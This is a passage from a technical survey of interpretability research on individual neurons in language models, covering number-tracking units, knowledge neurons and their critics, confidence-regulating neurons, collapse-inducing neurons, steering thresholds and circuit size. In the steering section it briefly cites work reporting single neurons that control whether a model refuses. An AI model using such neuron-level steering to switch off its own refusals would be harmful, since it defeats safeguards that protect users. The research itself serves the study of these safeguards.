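where both gates lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit has stored −1 for a singular subject, and the word "cars" then produces a candidate value of 0.8. With the forget gate at 0.98 and the input gate at 0.02, the new memory is −0.96, and the subject's number survives. With the gates at 0.1 and 0.9, the memory would become 0.62, and "cars" would have overwritten "boy". The two number units behave in the first way. They store the number at the subject, keep their input gates nearly closed until the verb, and then pass the number to the output.

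Another unit, 1150, appears to control the gates of the two number units. Its value stays high from the subject to the main verb, even when a clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to the number units are among the strongest in the network, and they push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0.

The network can still handle simple sentences because it has a second mechanism. Ten other units store whether the most recent noun was singular or plural, which gives the right verb form in "The boy greets" but the wrong one in "The boy near the cars greets". When Lakretz and colleagues removed these ten units, accuracy on the simple sentences fell significantly more than when they removed ten units at random.

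Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested whether this was specific to one network. They trained 20 Italian models that differed only in their random starting weights, ranked each model's units by individual effect, and removed them cumulatively. When a plural subject was followed by a singular noun, every model's accuracy fell to chance after fewer than four units were removed, and average accuracy reached chance after two, or about 0.15% of the total. Removing more units pushed accuracy below chance because the models then defaulted to the singular. Accuracy for singular subjects was consistently less affected. Results for grammatical gender were similar, with average accuracy close to chance after three units were removed.

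The mechanism also predicts that a model with so few units for carrying number over a distance should be unable to track two long dependencies at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the units already hold the number of "boy" when the model reaches "farmer", so they can't also hold the number needed for the inner verb, "watches". The Italian model fell below chance on such inner verbs, while Italian speakers made more errors than usual but stayed above chance. Few claims about single units have passed a test like this, in which the proposed mechanism predicts a behaviour that the researchers had not used to find it.

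### Knowledge neurons and their critics

The most influential claim about single neurons in transformers is that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) argued this in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, using a version with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They looked for the neurons that express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

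1. Write several prompts for the fact in different words, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. For each prompt, use integrated gradients to score every neuron's effect on the probability of the correct answer, in 20 steps from zero to its normal activation.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
4. Of these, keep only the neurons that pass on most of the prompts, to exclude any that respond to the wording.

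Across 27,738 facts, Dai and colleagues' method selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while two facts about different relations shared an average of 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by an average of 31.17%. When they instead selected neurons by activation size, setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability by an average of 1.47%.

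They also tried to rewrite facts by editing about four neurons per fact. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold in the last step until the average was between two and five neurons, so the count of about four largely reflects that choice rather than how many neurons a fact involves. The effects are also moderate. A 29% fall would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, which may well leave the answer unchanged.

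In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether such neurons hold knowledge. They applied the same method to grammar, using sentences in which "this" or "that" must agree with a singular noun and "these" or "those" with a plural one. In BERT, the method selected one neuron shared by the two singular words and another shared by the two plural words. Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words, much as suppressing knowledge neurons changes the probability of a fact. For both grammar and facts, however, the edits had little effect on which word was most probable. They concluded that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

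Their result shows that the method selects neurons that make a particular word more likely, whatever the reason, but not that the neurons for facts are spurious. A neuron that promoted "Dublin" in any text about Ireland could pass all four steps. Dai and colleagues have some evidence that their neurons for the Irish capital respond to that fact more than to other text about Dublin. The neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that calls Dublin the capital, and 1.27 on one that calls it an iconic destination.

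Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, raised the more general problem that a successful edit gives little evidence of where a model stores a fact. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using causal tracing, which is activation patching with noise added to the subject of the sentence. They then edited each fact at various layers with ROME, which makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP layer.

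Tracing where a model stores a fact did little to help predict how well an edit at a given layer would work. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

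Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers have contributed, which is plausible because every layer adds to the same residual stream. They tested whole layers, so their results do not directly contradict Dai and colleagues. But the results do undermine the use of editing to confirm where a fact is stored. Rewriting a fact by editing four neurons shows that those neurons can change the answer, but the original fact may still have come from elsewhere.

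A later replication found the opposite effect. *Darkness Visible* (2026) computed gradient scores for the neurons in one layer of a language model on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to a fixed group of 27, and eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. According to the paper, these neurons promote common function words and score highly because they influence every prediction. Dai and colleagues selected neurons differently, keeping only about four per fact, and found almost no overlap between relations. Even so, a high gradient score is not enough to show that a neuron stores a fact.

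Researchers have more recently looked for neurons that represent one part of a fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons tied to a relation rather than to any one fact. Deactivating more of these neurons made the model get more facts wrong, which suggests that each relation is spread over many neurons. It also sometimes improved answers about other relations. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that the neurons researchers identify have limited effects because knowledge is spread over many neurons.

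*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks instead for neurons that respond to one person or thing, and reports candidates in the early layers of seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, activating one of these neurons at a placeholder word often let the model recall facts about the matching entity. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models. A neuron that identifies the subject of a question would also fit the earlier results better than one that stores the answer, because the model could use the subject neuron to recall many different facts.

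### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons have a measurable function but represent no topic. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied two kinds in the last layer of transformers, entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

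Entropy neurons have output vectors with unusually large norms, but adding these vectors to the residual stream has almost no direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions barely affect the output, and six entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions.

These neurons work through the rescaling step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A neuron that adds a long vector in the unused dimensions makes the stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, giving probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles the size of the stream, the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident.

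Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of mediation analysis. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's prediction error over 25,600 tokens, then repeated the test with the rescaling factor fixed at its original value. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases most of it. Breaking the logits down into separate contributions, which assumes a fixed rescaling factor, would therefore miss much of what these neurons do.

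One entropy neuron, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. In one example, where a writer had misspelt "mesotherapy" as "mesotheraphy", GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the error by making the model less confident. When a confident prediction is right, the neuron slightly increases the error. It is also active when a passage repeats and the model becomes very sure of the next token. On repeated text, preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average cut the entropy by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

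Token-frequency neurons change confidence in another way. When a model has little information for predicting the next token, its prediction moves closer to the overall frequency of each token in its training text. Token-frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from these frequencies by raising or lowering each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. The model overpredicts these tokens on average, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

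The texts that most activate a confidence neuron probably have no subject in common. The neuron's function is visible only in its effect on the output.

### Neurons whose loss destroys all language ability

Removing a neuron can also disrupt a behaviour by damaging the model as a whole. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. They measured collapse by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so higher is worse. They added random noise to an input text, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero one after another until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

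In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, removing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely impair the model. Removing three from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. After neurons were removed, three models with 70 billion parameters or more scored zero on all seven benchmarks Qin and colleagues tried, which covered areas such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. For a given model, the method found the same neurons whatever the subject or language of the text, provided the text was longer than about ten tokens.

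The collapse is sudden. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons in each of two Llama models.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.5 at most | 13.7 at most |
| Any three | 24.9 at most | 30.2 at most |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The results look more like redundancy than the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe, since any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model working. In such a circuit, each neuron would depend on the others, so removing one should do serious damage.

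This study also uses "neuron" in a broader sense. The published proportions imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, but its MLP layers contain only 458,752 hidden units. Most of the critical neurons are in the down-projection, which turns hidden activations into the vector an MLP adds to the residual stream. Some may therefore be coordinates of that vector, perhaps related to the extreme values that a few of the stream's coordinates take. Qin and colleagues obtained the same results at higher numerical precision and concluded that the neurons are not outliers of scale. That test rules out rounding errors but not unusually large activations.

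Every behaviour depends on these neurons, so they are not specific to any one behaviour. By contrast, removing one of the number units described by Lakretz and colleagues affects only sentences whose subject has a particular number, and leaves simple sentences intact.

### How hard to push a neuron

Steering a neuron raises a similar problem, because a strong enough push can destroy the text before it produces the intended change. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) proposes a way to predict which will happen first. The intervention adds a multiple t of a neuron's output vector v to the residual stream r. What matters is how large the added vector is compared with the stream:

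g = t × (length of v) / (length of r).

Later layers rescale the stream before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction. Since v is usually almost perpendicular to r, the cosine similarity between the new stream and v is

g / √(1 + g²).

This cosine rises from 0 towards 1 as the push gets stronger. The behaviour changes at a value Liu calls the trigger, and the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical at another value, the ceiling. A neuron can control a behaviour only if the trigger is below the ceiling, and the range between them is the control window.

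One of Liu's examples is a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply when a prompt asks it to add. The model starts to multiply when the cosine between the residual stream and the neuron's output vector reaches about 0.3, and its text collapses at about 0.84. If the stream had length 100 and the output vector length 2, a push of t = 10 would do nothing, multiplication would begin at about t = 16, and the text would collapse at about t = 77. A researcher who tried only t = 100 would conclude that the neuron only disrupts the text.

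Another neuron, in Qwen3-4B, switches the model's replies from English to Chinese. One in Qwen3.5-2B, with a trigger of about 0.6, makes the model answer every simple sum with "mathematically impossible". *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports single neurons in seven models that control whether the model refuses.

The rule is close to a definition, as Liu acknowledges, because control without collapse means that the change comes before the collapse. Its value depends on predicting the two thresholds in advance. The ceiling can be predicted fairly well from the weights and one ordinary run of the model. In seven of the eight models tested, collapse came when the added vector was on average 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream. In Gemma-3-4B it came at 0.31 times, apparently because almost all of that model's stream lies along one dimension. For 15 neurons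 not used to develop the theory, the predicted ceiling was off by an average of 0.14 on the cosine scale.

The trigger is harder to predict. Liu estimates it from the type of behaviour, because the theory gives no way to derive it from the weights. The resulting predictions of whether each neuron had a usable window were right for 11 of the 15, while always predicting "yes" would have been right for 10.

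Liu also found that gradients poorly predict which neurons can control a behaviour. In a pool of 61 neurons, the multiplication neuron ranked last by gradient. The neuron that switches the language to Chinese was in the bottom few per cent, although it worked on all 12 test prompts. A gradient measures the effect of a very small push, and pushing these neurons has almost no effect until the push is large enough for later layers to amplify it.

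Neurons with long output vectors also tend to get high gradient scores, and they reach the ceiling at a smaller push. Ranking neurons by the curvature of the effect does not solve the problem. In a scan of 200 neurons for the arithmetic switch, this ranking mostly picked out ones that did nothing when pushed. Liu instead looks for neurons whose activations differ between contrasting prompts, then tests them at several strengths. The comparison covers only gradients measured at the model's normal state, so it does not show that integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, would fail in the same way.

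*What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, an informal census from the Neuron Persona Library, gives some idea of how often pushing one neuron changes an answer. It pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, asking "Who are you?" each time. Each push added a vector between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the stream, and the census kept the reply to the strongest push that still gave coherent text. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

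The census used a single prompt, and another AI model labelled the replies without a human check. When 580 clear cases were rerun under slightly different computing conditions, 536 gave the same kind of result. The published method includes no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so it's unclear how many of these replies depend on the particular neuron and how many would follow from any change of that size.

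## How few neurons a behaviour needs

One neuron can sometimes change a model's answer, but most behaviours depend on a group of neurons. To measure the group's size, researchers rank neurons by their estimated effect, intervene on the top ones, and check how small the group can get before the result changes. Published counts for transformers range from one to more than a thousand neurons. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a neuron, what they replace the original activation with, and whether the group has to preserve a behaviour or only alter it.

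### Three senses of "sparse"

A model has sparse activations if few of its neurons are active on any one input. Active ReLU neurons are easy to count because inactive ones output exactly zero. The gated neurons in current models do not output exact zeros, but *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these models are still sparse in effect. A behaviour is sparse if few neurons affect it, however many others are active. An activation vector is sparse in a dictionary, which is a long learned list of vectors, if it is close to the sum of a few entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary.

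The smallest Gemma 3 model that inneratom-ai tested needed about 14,000 active neurons per token to keep its prediction error low, but far fewer may determine whether a verb is singular or plural. A dictionary entry usually involves many neurons, so a sum of five entries can involve a whole layer of neurons. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that in late layers, close to half of the active entries in dictionaries that imitate an MLP layer match single neurons. The experiments below count the neurons that matter to a behaviour.

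### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Verb agreement, which two units largely control in an older LSTM, is also the standard test for transformers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) compared circuits on this task and found that they needed far more neurons than SAE entries. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later found the same gap in Pythia-70M, a very small model. About 100 SAE entries accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

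Arora and colleagues reached a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They used four types of unfinished sentence:

- "The parents" (are / is)
- "The athlete that the managers" (like / likes)
- "The athlete that the managers like" (does / do)
- "The secretaries near the cars" (have / has)

Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. A neuron that the researchers "keep" computes its activation normally, and every other neuron takes its average activation over a set of sentences. Faithfulness and completeness are then

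faithfulness = [m(only the group kept) − m(none kept)] / [m(all kept) − m(none kept)]

completeness = [m(all but the group kept) − m(none kept)] / [m(all kept) − m(none kept)].

Suppose m is 4.0 in the normal model and 0.2 with every neuron set to its average. If m is 3.8 with every neuron outside the group set to its average, faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2), or about 0.95. If m is 0.4 with only the group's neurons set to their averages, completeness is (0.4 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2), or about 0.05. A perfect group would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

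Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect scores on both measures with about 200 neurons. They count a neuron at each word position as a separate unit, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. By this count, a five-word sentence has about 2.3 million units, and the 200 they used are less than 0.01% of them.

The figure of 200 leaves out two parts of the computation. The experiment selects only among MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb still work. A neuron fixed at its average activation also still contributes whatever is common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons are therefore the ones whose activations have to vary for the model to distinguish singular from plural, and producing a verb at all may take many more.

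Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier researchers found neurons so much less compact. The first is that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP output, where circuits are about 100 times larger than in the MLP activations. A few activations had very large estimated effects, so a short list captured most of the total. These activations came from layers throughout the model, while the important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

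The other reason is the method for ranking neurons. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE entries, but RelP closed that gap. Activations also kept their advantage over outputs when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons without paired sentences, and when they replaced activations with zero instead of the average. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, activations again gave much smaller circuits than outputs and came close to SAEs.

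One of these circuits handles sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", neurons in the middle layers represent whether the subject is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, most of the important neurons are in the last few layers and affect the verb's form. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and the circuit includes it at both "secretaries" and "near".

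A small set of neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections as well, but needed to keep about 100,000 of them for a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A smaller group can work if it includes an attention head. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit of 18 neurons and one head in Pythia-1b, a model with about 1 billion parameters. Some of the neurons amplify the signal for grammatical number at the subject, the head carries it to the position before the verb, and other neurons there turn it into a preference for a singular or plural verb. A few of the neurons at that position seem to work against subject-verb agreement. The circuit is nearly as necessary and sufficient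 as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons. Another attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry number information, so the circuit is not the complete mechanism.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Verb agreement needs one piece of information, but answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires a model to combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this type for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. This count excludes 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues removed by hand because they appeared in every circuit, whatever the task.

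They then picked 23 neurons with especially clear automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

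One neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect on its own. According to its automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". They take this as evidence that the model identifies the state internally and then maps it to a capital.

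The result fits that explanation, since a model that had memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair would have no obvious reason to answer "Texas" instead. But the neuron is one of 257 with a sizeable contribution. It determines which of two answers the model gives once the rest of the network has made both likely, and steering it does not show how many neurons are needed to make them likely. The choice of the 23 neurons also depended on whether people could understand their descriptions, so 23 is not an estimate of how many neurons the task needs.

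The contribution of single neurons is clearer in arithmetic. On 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that affect the answer only when the sum ends in a particular digit, and found at least one for every digit. For sums ending in 2, the best neuron had a higher estimated effect on a matching problem than on a non-matching one 99.8% of the time. As a check, they searched for neurons that depend on the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost none apart from one for 2 and one for 5, the two numbers in that range that divide 10.

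### Switching on a task with 64 numbers

The agreement experiment tests which neurons preserve something the model already does. Researchers can also test how few activations they need to change to make a model do something new. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that contained only a word and a space for the answer, with no indication of the task. They then tried to make the models perform a particular task, such as translating the word into French, by adding constants to a small number of activations.

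The "neurons" here are the individual coordinates of each attention head's output at the last position of the prompt. Each model has between about 70,000 and 147,000 of them. The method finds a set of a chosen size, such as 64, in four steps.

1. Run the model on prompts with ten worked examples of the task and on prompts with none, and calculate the difference in each coordinate's average.
2. Estimate with a gradient how much adding this difference would raise the logit of the correct answer.
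3. Start with the 64 coordinates that have the largest estimated effects.
4. Repeatedly adjust which coordinates are in the set and how much to add to each, taking account of the changes already made.

The last step matters because the effects interact. If a model multiplies two activations, both equal to 3, raising one of them by 1 adds 3 to the product, but raising both by 1 adds 7. In Llama 3.2, some of the 16 coordinates with the highest estimated effects on translation lowered the logit of the correct answer.

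Ernst and colleagues used 12 tasks to compare their method with function vectors, a standard method that averages the outputs of influential attention heads and adds the result to the residual stream. The answer appears in the prompt in six of the tasks, such as picking the fruit from a list of three words, but not in the other six, such as naming a country's capital. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on new prompts, with function vectors added at the best layer for each task.

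| Model | Answer in the prompt? | No intervention | Function vector | 64 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 2 | 57 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 28 | 63 | 98 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 4 | 33 | 87 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 3 | 43 | 98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 1 | not applicable | 86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 12 | not applicable | 96 |

Sixty-four coordinates are less than 0.1% of the total in each model, and 4 to 32 were often enough. Accuracy often matched that of a prompt with ten worked examples. Sets of 4 to 32 worked much better when the coordinates came from several layers, but a single layer was sufficient for sets of 64 or more.

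The comparison with function vectors is not quite fair, because Ernst and colleagues optimised each set for its task, while a function vector is an average. Without the last step, and with one shared strength for all 64 coordinates, accuracy was 53% to 74%, which is still higher than the function vectors' scores but by a much smaller margin.

These coordinates also differ from MLP neurons in that no nonlinear function acts on them individually, so their axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. The result with 64 coordinates therefore shows that a small, well-chosen change can switch on a task, but it gives little reason to think that each coordinate has its own meaning.

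A second experiment suggests that many of the coordinates are not specific to one behaviour. Ernst and colleagues used the method to make Gemma 2 models write about particular concepts, and examined 150 successful interventions on the 9-billion-parameter model. Each intervention changed 256 coordinates. The concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to scientific topics, but 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of the interventions. The remaining coordinates partly reflected the content, since interventions that shared more coordinates tended to have related concepts.

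### Every subset of 12 neurons

Researchers who report that a group of neurons changes a model's answer rarely report how many of those neurons are needed. In one demonstration, Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied smaller groups in smaller models, which made it possible to test every combination of neurons. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 (2¹²) subsets, including the empty one.

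Yavuz first gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected the 12 MLP neurons whose removal did the most damage and measured the answer margin between the two letters. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also affected reworded questions in the same way, and lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. For almost every subset of the 12, the effect of zeroing the neurons together equalled the sum of the effects of zeroing each one alone.

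These neurons showed no sign of carrying information about the particular question, even though the results above are, by the usual standards, good evidence that they help to recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin did not change. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12, so they were nearly constant, like the neuron in the earlier hypothetical example. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions. Neither a comparison with random neurons nor a test on new questions can detect this problem, because a constant contribution matters equally on every question.

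The second study used 20 questions that combine two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on the 10 or 11 questions that each model could answer reliably. This time the intervention copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer "flips" if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar".

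The full group flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, and random neurons never did. In 26 cases the model's generated text began with the intermediate answer. Within the groups that worked, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons, with a median of four in Qwen and two in the other models. For the *Lion King* question, this took four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

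These groups were much more specific than the one for capitals. They had nearly the same effects on rewordings of their own question and only small effects on other questions. However, copying in activations from an unrelated two-fact question also lowered the margin by about 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This happened mostly when the model was unsure, in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 and 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the data, but the pattern is expected if the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, and the group contains four separate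 sets of three. If the margin is 8.5, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. The effects in the experiment were roughly additive, although the effect of a subset was usually about 20% smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

The number of neurons needed to flip an answer depends partly on how close the model already was to giving a different one. All the counts also come from only the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, mostly for their individual effects. A larger pool might contain smaller sets that flip an answer, or more alternative sets.

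### Sufficient, necessary and unique sets

A set of neurons is sufficient to preserve a behaviour if the model still shows the behaviour when only that set works normally. The set is unique if no substantially different set passes the same tests of sufficiency and necessity. Neither property guarantees that the set is the smallest possible.

If patching either of two separate groups of neurons turns "Paris" into "France", then the model needs the normal activations of both groups to say "Paris", so neither group is sufficient to produce that answer alone. Yavuz's small subsets are of this kind. They show that patching a small group in any of several places can change an answer, which is compatible with many neurons producing it.

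The evidence for the 200 agreement neurons is stronger, because they pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity. But a set that passes both may not be the only one, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They studied connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the task of choosing the right name. After finding one set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, they searched again with a penalty for reusing any connection in that set.

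The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each just under 4% of the total, and both gave 100% accuracy. They shared only 96 connections. Removing the first set reduced accuracy to 46%, which is about chance, so it also passed the test of necessity. Yet more than 90% of the second set was still in place. In 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared every time.

Chen and colleagues also found three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy with everything else set to zero. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so testing them one at a time would miss all three. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

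They conclude that many mechanisms for the task coexist in the model and are active in normal use. The experiments don't establish this, because a search over more than 30,000 connections can assemble a set that works in isolation but contributes little when the whole model is running. The results do show that finding one small set that works is weak evidence that no others exist.

Some differences between circuits are artefacts of the search that found them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies an earlier sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered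 at least 99% of circuit performance. A smaller test on verb agreement gave a similar result. These circuits did share a core, perhaps because the search did not favour circuits that differed from one another.

Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's apparent quality depends on what the test leaves intact. Many researchers select particular connections but then keep every outgoing connection of the components involved. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. The test behind the agreement result keeps all the connections of each selected neuron, which helps to explain why about 200 neurons were enough when the same researchers needed about 100,000 connections.

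## Superposition, and the dispute over whether neurons are the right unit

A circuit of 200 neurons explains little if nobody can tell what each neuron represents. Until recently, most researchers thought neurons were usually this hard to interpret, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It gives the standard reading that cats and cars share no property the neuron could be detecting.

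One hypothesis for the polysemanticity observed in neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so several concepts have to share each neuron. But concepts can also share neurons when the model has enough dimensions for all of them. Suppose two neurons store concept A as the activations (0.6, 0.8) and concept B as (0.8, −0.6). These directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can detect either concept without interference from the other, yet both concepts activate the first neuron. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are no more concepts than neurons.

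A neuron may also represent a single concept that the researcher fails to recognise. For example, a neuron that responded to dogs, televisions and fishing could represent things for which Britain has required a licence, but a researcher who didn't know about the licences would see no connection between them.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of concept values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. The simplest interesting case has three concepts and two dimensions. The network can place the concepts 120 degrees apart:

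A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

It stores a set of active concepts by adding their directions. To read a concept back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction and applies ReLU to remove negative readings.

| Active concepts | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
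| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are active, the output still shows which two, but each has a value of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the network recovers nothing.

The alternative is to give A and B perpendicular directions and ignore C, always reading it as 0. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the concepts occur. Suppose each has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0, independently of the others, and the network's score is its total squared error. Ignoring C costs p on average. In the 120-degree arrangement, two active concepts cost 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and three cost 3, so the average is

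3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

If p is 0.01, this loss is 0.00015, about 1/66 of the loss from ignoring C. If p is 0.5, it is 0.56, more than the 0.5 lost by ignoring C. Superposition reduces the loss only when the concepts are rarely active together.

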